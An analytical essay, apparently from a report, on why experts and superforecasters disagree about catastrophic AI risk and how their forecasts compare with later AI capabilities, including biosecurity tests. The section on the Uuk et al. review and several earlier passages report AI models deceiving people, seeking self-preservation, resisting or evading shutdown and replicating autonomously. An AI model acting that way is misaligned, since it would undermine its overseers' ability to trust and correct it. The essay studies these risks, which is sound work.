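The experts also gave higher probabilities for the other extinction risks, but the difference was greatest for AI. The two groups' track records don't show which group is right, since *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions.

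Critics thought the debate had been too shallow to change minds. Participants had to spread their attention over 59 questions, some teams hardly talked, and many of the experts had not specialised in risks from advanced AI. The institute designed its next study partly to test these criticisms.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were worried about one. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers found them through Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and the effective altruism community, which has long been interested in AI risk.

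Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants argued on an online forum, and the organisers moderated about 35 one-hour video calls between members of opposing groups. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

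The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

These results show the danger of pooling answers across groups. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. The median of all 22 answers would therefore have been 2.2%, which falls between the two groups and matches nobody's answer. The mean would have been about 12%.

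Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, one of which was that the groups had not understood each other. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. The sceptics could explain, for example, why an AI system with almost any goal might seek resources and resist shutdown. This is fairly good evidence against the explanation, but some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and people can repeat an argument without grasping its force.

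Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, an event in the next few years could bring them together. Participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for such events, using the same measure of value of information as the conditional trees. They then made forecasts on the most promising. These are some of the events that would have moved each side most:

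| Event by 2030 | Group | Probability of event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% |
| Careful thinkers mostly agree on a theoretical way to make AI systems pursue human goals | Concerned | 5% | 2% |
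| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% |
| Superforecasters think it over 90% likely that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Six questions were uninformative to the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the US government would require pre-release tests of AI systems.

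The question most likely to reduce disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate autonomously, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a laboratory. For one typical pair, the estimates of catastrophe were:

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows the result | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
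| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The sceptic gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and the concerned participant 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these by the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. (They report a reduction of about 5%, using a logarithmic measure.)

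Even this small improvement depends on whose probability that evaluators will find something is used for the weighting. With the concerned participant's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because coherent people can't expect their own estimates to fall on average. With the sceptic's 15%, it is 20.9 points. The gap narrows because the sceptic thinks it more likely that evaluators will find nothing, which would reassure the concerned participant.

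The remaining explanations, different expectations about the more distant future and different views of the world in general, had more support. The gap between the groups depended heavily on which outcome the organisers asked about and over what period:

| Outcome | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (first estimate) | 0.1% | 25% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
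| Any of several severe outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The last question included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Both groups thought it likely that AI would surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The near-agreement over 1,000 years should be read with some caution, because people who have little idea about a distant event may give moderate probabilities for that reason alone.

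The sceptics also tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many animal species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. This account fits the discussions well, but it rests on the organisers' interpretation of what people wrote and said. The organisers did not measure how much of the gap between the groups these starting points explain.

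### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field (2025) surveyed 111 people in AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. This is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' 80 hours of study.

Field asked respondents how well they knew technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive for self-preservation.

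Those who saw AI as a tool knew fewer of the safety terms. Among people familiar with *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn a badly behaved system off. Among the others, 41% did. Only 21% of all respondents knew *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with different goals would seek similar means such as self-preservation, well or fairly well. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which understates their knowledge.)

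Familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly linked to overall concern. Its correlation with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. It is also unclear which caused the other, since worry may have led people to read about the topic. And people can hold an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation, although 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence".

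In a small experiment, Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and then asked about the same statements again. The answers changed too little to show that any text had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but this result and the follow-up to the tournament together suggest that more information alone would not remove most of the disagreement.

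The sample limits what else the survey can show. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship in Cambridge where he carried out the project. Their published average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so that comparison probably included only seven of them.

### Major harm and the speed of progress

Superforecasters don't always give lower estimates than experts. In May and June 2026, LEAP's panel estimated the probability that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyber-attacks. The long dispute between experts and superforecasters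 therefore seems to be about extreme outcomes rather than whether AI will do serious damage.

Experts and superforecasters also estimated when the event would happen if it does, and both groups gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by 62%, the experts' probability that the event happens at all, gives them an overall probability of very roughly 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

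The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues was much more pessimistic than LEAP. It put the probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 from "dangerous capabilities" alone at 21.5%, despite using a far higher threshold for deaths. Some of this difference comes from the questions, since Saeri and colleagues covered more kinds of harm and assumed no new safeguards. But they also let experts choose which risks to rate, and reported averages where LEAP reported medians.

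LEAP's estimates depend strongly on how fast AI improves before 2030. The median expert's probabilities of a global catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, for both 2050 and 2100, are five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all such risk this century to AI, but roughly 30% if progress is slow.

The assumed pace of AI progress matters less for a familiar harm like cybercrime. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it is rapid. If progress is rapid, the median expert also sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

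These conditional forecasts help show how much of the wider disagreement could be about the speed of progress. Someone certain of slow progress would put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%, and someone certain of rapid progress would put it at 10%. If two people accept both figures, their views on progress before 2030 can make their forecasts differ by at most a factor of five. The sceptics and the concerned participants differed by a factor of 32 even on the probability that 60% of humanity would die, so they must also have disagreed about what powerful AI would do, or about progress after 2030.

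### Separating the sources of disagreement

Experts can give different numbers because they interpret the question differently. In that case, a precise definition should bring their answers closer. The follow-up study gave a precise definition, which even specified the size of the world economy after a collapse, but the gap remained. Differing interpretations are a bigger problem in Field's survey, where "catastrophic risks" was left undefined. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

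If experts disagree because they have different evidence, sharing it should reduce the disagreement. The two groups shared their evidence for eight weeks with little effect. But some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of how quickly models have improved at a task, is hard to convey in a forum post.

Experts who agree about all the evidence can still disagree about the risk because they have different *priors*, the probabilities they held before considering that evidence. The sceptics started at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%, so the concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics'. If both groups agree that some incident is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the sceptics rise to 1% and the concerned group to 77%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 333, and the gap in percentage points has tripled. Raising a sceptic from 0.1% to 25%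 would take evidence 333 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, and few incidents short of a disaster are likely to be that clear.

Disagreement can also come from how the panel was chosen. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how divided AI experts are in general. Samotsvety, a group of 13 experienced forecasters, gave much higher estimates of AI risk than the tournament's superforecasters, so it is unsafe to assume that skilled forecasters share one view.

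### What would show a bias

Either side can accuse the other of bias, but the accusation is useful only if the data would look different with the bias than without it.

Overconfident experts are wrong more often than their probabilities imply. Nobody can check this for human extinction, but organisers can watch how the estimates move. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, a coherent person at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of later rising above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. If a third of the people at 0.1% pass 1% within a few years, the group was probably overconfident. But one event could persuade them all, so the test needs several years and several topics.

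*Availability* means judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. One sign would be estimates that jump after a widely reported incident and fall back as the news fades, although nobody has learned anything reassuring. The fall in the concerned group's estimates during the excitement over GPT-4 could have been this effect or a sensible response to new policies, and only a later survey of the same people could distinguish the two. Numbers that participants have already seen can also act as anchors, pulling their estimates closer. The tournament gave participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. Withholding earlier estimates from a random half of a panel would reveal their influence.

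*Self-selection* occurs when people with strong views are more likely to take part. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This gap is a reason to suspect self-selection, but it doesn't show what caused what, because people may join that community after concluding that the risk is high. A better test is to pay a random sample of non-respondents enough that most of them answer, then compare their estimates with those of the original respondents. If the reluctant experts are less worried, the published median is too high.

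*Motivated judgement* means reaching the conclusion that suits one's interests or loyalties. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed more strongly than safety researchers that others overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 against 1.57 on a five-point scale). Industry employees may prefer to think their work is safe, and safety researchers may prefer to think theirs is needed, but the gap may also arise because people choose jobs that fit their existing beliefs. To test for motivated judgement, organisers could give experts two studies with the same method and opposite results, and ask how good the method is in each. Motivated experts would find more faults in the study whose result they dislike.

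Each side in the follow-up cared most about its own peers' opinions, which could also be a sign of loyalty. Rosenberg and colleagues think a more innocent explanation is more likely. If people whose reasoning someone trusts change their minds, they have probably learned something important.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn thinks that part of the disagreement comes from asking for a probability. A single number mixes randomness with ignorance, and he argues that ignorance is the larger problem for catastrophic AI risk because no similar events have happened. He proposes two other measures. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the die with three unseen sides, the belief that it will land on a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6.

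For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is C + I. To connect these with an ordinary probability, Lohn uses C/(C + N). He then shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could in principle have the same Belief:

| | *C* | *N* | *I* | Plausibility | Probability |
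|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this invented case, the groups agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Such a finding would be useful because it would give researchers a reason to look for evidence of safety instead of repeating the arguments for danger. Lohn acknowledges that nobody can recover these numbers from the original forecasts, and thinks that the real groups probably differed in Belief as well. He also notes that *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, recommends giving more weight to alternatives of this kind.

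The size of the disagreement depends on how the figures are converted to probabilities. If an analyst splits the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, which is another reasonable convention, the same figures give about 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group, a twofold difference instead of a 250-fold one.

Combining experts' answers is even harder. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and another 20%. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, Dempster's rule, the standard formula, gives a combined Belief of 32%, because both experts have evidence for catastrophe and neither has evidence against it. If both instead assign the remainder to no catastrophe, the same rule gives 4.2%. In that second case, Yager's rule counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

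These formulas assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts mostly read the same papers. If 20 of them are each 15% certain and otherwise ignorant, their combined Belief comes to 96%, even if all 20 based their 15% on the same article. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for shared evidence, but organisers would first have to judge how much the experts share.

Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results when experts conflict. In an example by Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Under the rule, the tumour becomes certain, since it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Lohn accepts that strange and varied results are an important shortcoming of the approach.

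Defenders of probability can add that it doesn't have to hide ignorance. Besides giving ranges, experts can say how much a particular discovery would change their estimates, as they did in the follow-up study. Probabilities also have an established scoring method, and experts have more practice with them. Lohn replies that communicating risk matters more here than measuring it accurately. That is a fair aim, but a very high Plausibility may communicate little, because almost any poorly understood hazard would have one. A government couldn't use it to decide which hazard to deal with first.

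Lohn's practical proposal is more modest than his theory. He would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. The two extra questions take little time, and organisers can use the answers without the combination formulas. Organisers can also test whether the questions measure ignorance, because experts who report more ignorance should change their estimates more when new evidence arrives.

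## Checking the judgements against later AI systems

Most forecasts of harm from AI cannot be checked for years, but some forecasts of hazardous capabilities already can. Organisers can use these to learn whether forecasters expect such capabilities too early or too late, and whether the same errors affect their estimates of harm.

### Scoring a forecast

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares AI progress in 2025 with the predictions 421 people made in an online survey around the start of that year. The respondents were volunteers who had mostly found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and few had more than five years' experience in AI, so this was not an expert panel in the usual sense. But some questions were directly about hazardous capabilities. OpenAI rated the danger from its own models in four areas, on a scale from "low" to "critical",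 and respondents estimated the probability that each rating would rise.

For three of the areas, these are the squared differences between the median forecasts and the outcomes, and their average, the Brier score:

| Change in OpenAI's rating | Median forecast | Did it happen? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
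| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Average | | | 0.26 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the median forecasts. Nearly two-thirds of the total error came from the question about weapons. A model could reach "high" on that question by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by giving people with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents thought the models couldn't help develop new threats, and Epoch AI agrees, but it thinks they were wrong to doubt that models would help beginners much.

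Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, and a fourth could have changed the conclusion. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that the rating for persuasion would rise from medium to high, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, so nobody could settle the question. A "no" would have lowered the average score to 0.23, and a "yes" would have raised it to 0.28. OpenAI also rates its own models, and it might raise a rating early out of caution or late to avoid scrutiny.

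The same respondents forecast benchmark scores more accurately. On Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI showed its experts, the best score at the time was 35%. The median respondent expected 62% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 82%. Some had thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of cyber-attack skills. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, respondents expected 88%, and the best model reached about 81%. Their forecasts for a mathematics benchmark and a machine learning benchmark were almost exactly right.

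### What a forecast can show before its date

Suppose an expert gives a capability a 20% chance of appearing by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. If it has not appeared by the end of 2026, the expert should lower the second figure to

P(T ≤ 2030 | T > 2026) = (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 37.5%,

unless other evidence has changed their mind. An expert who still says 50% should be able to name that evidence. Organisers who survey the same people every year can check for this long before 2030.

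Early results are much more informative when the event happens than when it does not. Suppose a second expert gave only a 5% chance that the capability would appear by the end of 2026, compared with the first expert's 20%. If it appears by then, the first expert will have given that outcome four times the probability that the second did (0.20 / 0.05). If it does not, the second expert will have given that outcome only about 1.2 times the probability that the first did (0.95 / 0.80), so that result would do little to show whose forecast was better.

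Forecasters as a group can look more conservative than they are, because the error is immediately obvious when a capability arrives years ahead of its forecast date but may not become clear for years when a forecast is too early. A list of capabilities that arrived earlier than forecast is therefore weak evidence of a general bias unless it also includes the number of other capabilities the forecasters judged and the probability they gave each of arriving by now.

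### The virology test

The most striking early surprise comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Of its 46 specialists, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two. The specialists and the generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming that language models had reached each of thirteen levels of capability. They also forecast when models would reach those levels.

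One capability level was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers diagnosing and fixing problems in difficult laboratory procedures. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare models with the teams. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best team by April 2025, so the median forecast was more than five years too late.

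A comparison with individual virologists gave a similar result. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities. The o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists when compared on the same questions.

Part of the error may have come from underestimating the models that already existed. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says that models had begun to surpass experts a year before SecureBio measured it. That refers to individual experts, and matching the best team was harder. Still, a panel that underestimates today's models will probably forecast dates that are too late, even if it is right about the speed of progress. Organisers can reduce this problem by running the latest models on a test shortly before the survey and giving the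 panel the scores.

The institute thinks that models have probably reached a second of the thirteen levels, which concerned long written answers about biological threats. If the experts had given every level a 10% chance of being reached by April 2025, they should have expected one or two to be reached, so this result would not count against their forecasts. But their median date after 2030 suggests that most of them gave the virology test less than a 10% chance. The organisers investigated this test because the experts had linked it to a large increase in risk, not because they knew that models had passed it. The virology forecast was a real miss, but checking the experts' calibration would require the results for all thirteen levels.

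### A trial in which experts expected too much

Experts made the opposite error about what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help. Active Site, a non-profit that tests the use of AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

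Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three. These were the median forecasts and the results:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
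| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five successes in the first group and four in the second, too few to rule out that language models helped a little. But a 95% confidence interval for four successes out of 77 runs from about 2% to 13%, so chance does not explain the gap between 5.2% and the median forecast of 27%.

Parry and colleagues find that the superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists the least, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The virologists erred mostly by overestimating how well novices would do without a language model. They expected 30% to succeed, more than four times the actual figure. Their median forecasts with and without a model differ by 10 percentage points, and the superforecasters' differ by 8, so the two groups may have expected the models to help about equally.

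Respondents underestimated the models on the virology test but overestimated them in the trial, although both concern the same field. Even when a model can explain how to rescue a failed experiment, a beginner may be unable to describe the failure to it or may lack the manual skill to follow its advice. The trial gives experts a reason not to raise all their estimates, as they might if they heard only about the test.

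The trial result also makes answers to the survey's weapons question harder to judge. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's "high" rating, because OpenAI gave that rating to later models than those in the trial and its criterion covers people with basic training. But if someone gave the rating a 30% chance because they doubted that models would help beginners, their squared error of 0.49 overstates how wrong they were about the world.

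### LEAP's record so far

Few of LEAP's questions to its panel have reached their resolution dates. One from spring 2026 was about METR's *80% time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI model completes 80% of the time, where length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A system that can work alone for longer could also carry out longer attacks, though a longer time horizon is not a hazard in itself.

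When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what the record would be at the end of the year. Experts gave a median answer of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The public's median was already too low, because a record can only rise. The experts' median would also be too low if another model added more than 18 minutes to the record in the remaining seven months. Their forecast implied that the record would double about every seven months. It doubled in under three weeks, going by the date of METR's measurement, though the model must have had the ability earlier. Even if the final figure is well above 3.4 hours, one result would not prove a bias, because half of outcomes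 should exceed a well-calibrated median.

In a second case, a survey from late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

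The set contained only 15 problems, so the score of 33% means five correct answers, and the forecast of 14% was about two. On so small a test, an error of three problems made it look as if four years of expected progress had happened within weeks. A reader of the article pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that between them they had solved three different ones. The improvement from one to five therefore somewhat exaggerates how much more AI systems as a whole could do.

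LEAP also asked when AI systems would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark for forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that the leading systems' results are more consistent with matching superforecasters than with beating them, and warns that the results may change as more questions resolve. This is faster progress than a forecast of 2028 might suggest, but AI systems have not clearly beaten superforecasters, which is the event the forecast was about.

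### Deciding whether a property has appeared

Benchmark scores are easy to check, but it is much harder to settle whether AI systems can deceive their developers or replicate on their own, because experts can interpret the same experiments differently.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control. For each study, three of the reviewers separately judged whether the test measured the property at all, whether it covered the property's full scope, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote. A study that clearly failed on any of these points counted as "speculative". If a study mostly earned cautious ratings, they called the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible",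 depending on what the study had found. "Highly plausible" required mostly good ratings, and none of the eight properties reached it. These are the results for four of them:

| Property | Overall rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, several of which found models deceiving people, often under artificial instructions |
| Agency | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
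| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies with opposite results |

"Plausible" here describes the quality and direction of the evidence. It is not a probability, and it differs from Lohn's measure of the same name.

The rating for autonomous replication can be consistent with the steep rise in success rates in AISI's replication tests, because those tests took place in simplified settings. Whether a judge accepts such results could affect a forecaster's score more than the forecaster's skill does. For example, if a forecaster had given a 70% chance that "AI systems can replicate autonomously by the end of 2025", a judge who accepts the test results would record a squared error of 0.09, while a judge who demands evidence from realistic conditions would record 0.49.

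The result also depended on how strictly the reviewers scored. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". The rating would have been "highly implausible" with stricter scoring and could have been "weakly plausible" with more generous scoring. Organisers who expect such a dispute can name several judges in advance, give them a fixed scoring rule, and publish their votes.

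Questions that require strong evidence may never resolve "yes", or may do so only after an accident. Uuk and colleagues note that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions, since nobody should release a self-replicating system to find out whether it survives. Their review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so its verdict of "speculative" applies to the evidence about older models and cannot count as a "no" for those of late 2026.

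Clear criteria remove most of this discretion, but they also exclude events that nearly meet them. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that on 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had already released them, so the order did not count. Forecasters who expected early government action got no credit, although they had arguably understood the politics well.

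### Whether errors about capabilities affect forecasts of harm

Parry and colleagues also asked their respondents for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and asked again three months later, when the respondents knew the trial's results. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates of the probability that novices could reconstruct a whole virus fell by much more.

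A weak response to the trial can be reasonable, because an outbreak also requires either someone who wants to cause one and can obtain the materials, or a laboratory accident that may have nothing to do with AI. The trial gave no information about either. When respondents imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% succeeded without them, their median estimate for the outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. On these figures, a fivefold error about novices' success would change the estimate of harm by a little more than a factor of two.

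*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also converts capabilities into risk, using historical cases and expert judgement, and gives a steeper increase. It estimates that the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if a study of how attackers would operate also found a significant effect. The two estimates can't be compared directly, because the tasks and attackers differ from those in Active Site's trial. But analysts who start from similar findings about capabilities could clearly reach different conclusions about harm.

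In the earlier biosecurity study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if models matched the best team of virologists on the virology test by early 2026. A person who gave both answers would have to think the condition had at most a 20% chance of being met, since 0.2 × 1.5% already equals 0.3%. Once o3 had met the condition, that person should have raised their overall estimate to 1.5% or explained why the 1.5% estimate no longer applied.

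Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel after August 2025, months after the news about o3, and its median was still 0.3%. This panel had different members and judged a slightly broader event, which also included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Some of its members may not have heard about the test. The first panel may have imagined that a model able to pass the test could also do many other dangerous things. Naming a specific capability may also have made an epidemic easier to imagine, as naming a cause did in the older psychology experiments, in which case the 1.5% was partly a product of the question. The best way to find out would be to ask the original experts again.

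Accuracy about capabilities does not show whose estimates of harm deserve the most trust. The most accurate fifth of forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far from the whole sample's 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between accuracy on short-term questions and views on long-term risks in the 2022 tournament.

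Waiting to see whether the harm occurs would take too long. The probability of ten years without a large epidemic is 97% if the true yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.13. Forecasts about intermediate steps can be proved wrong much sooner. Parry and colleagues' respondents expect that 7% of novices with language models would complete the three tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.
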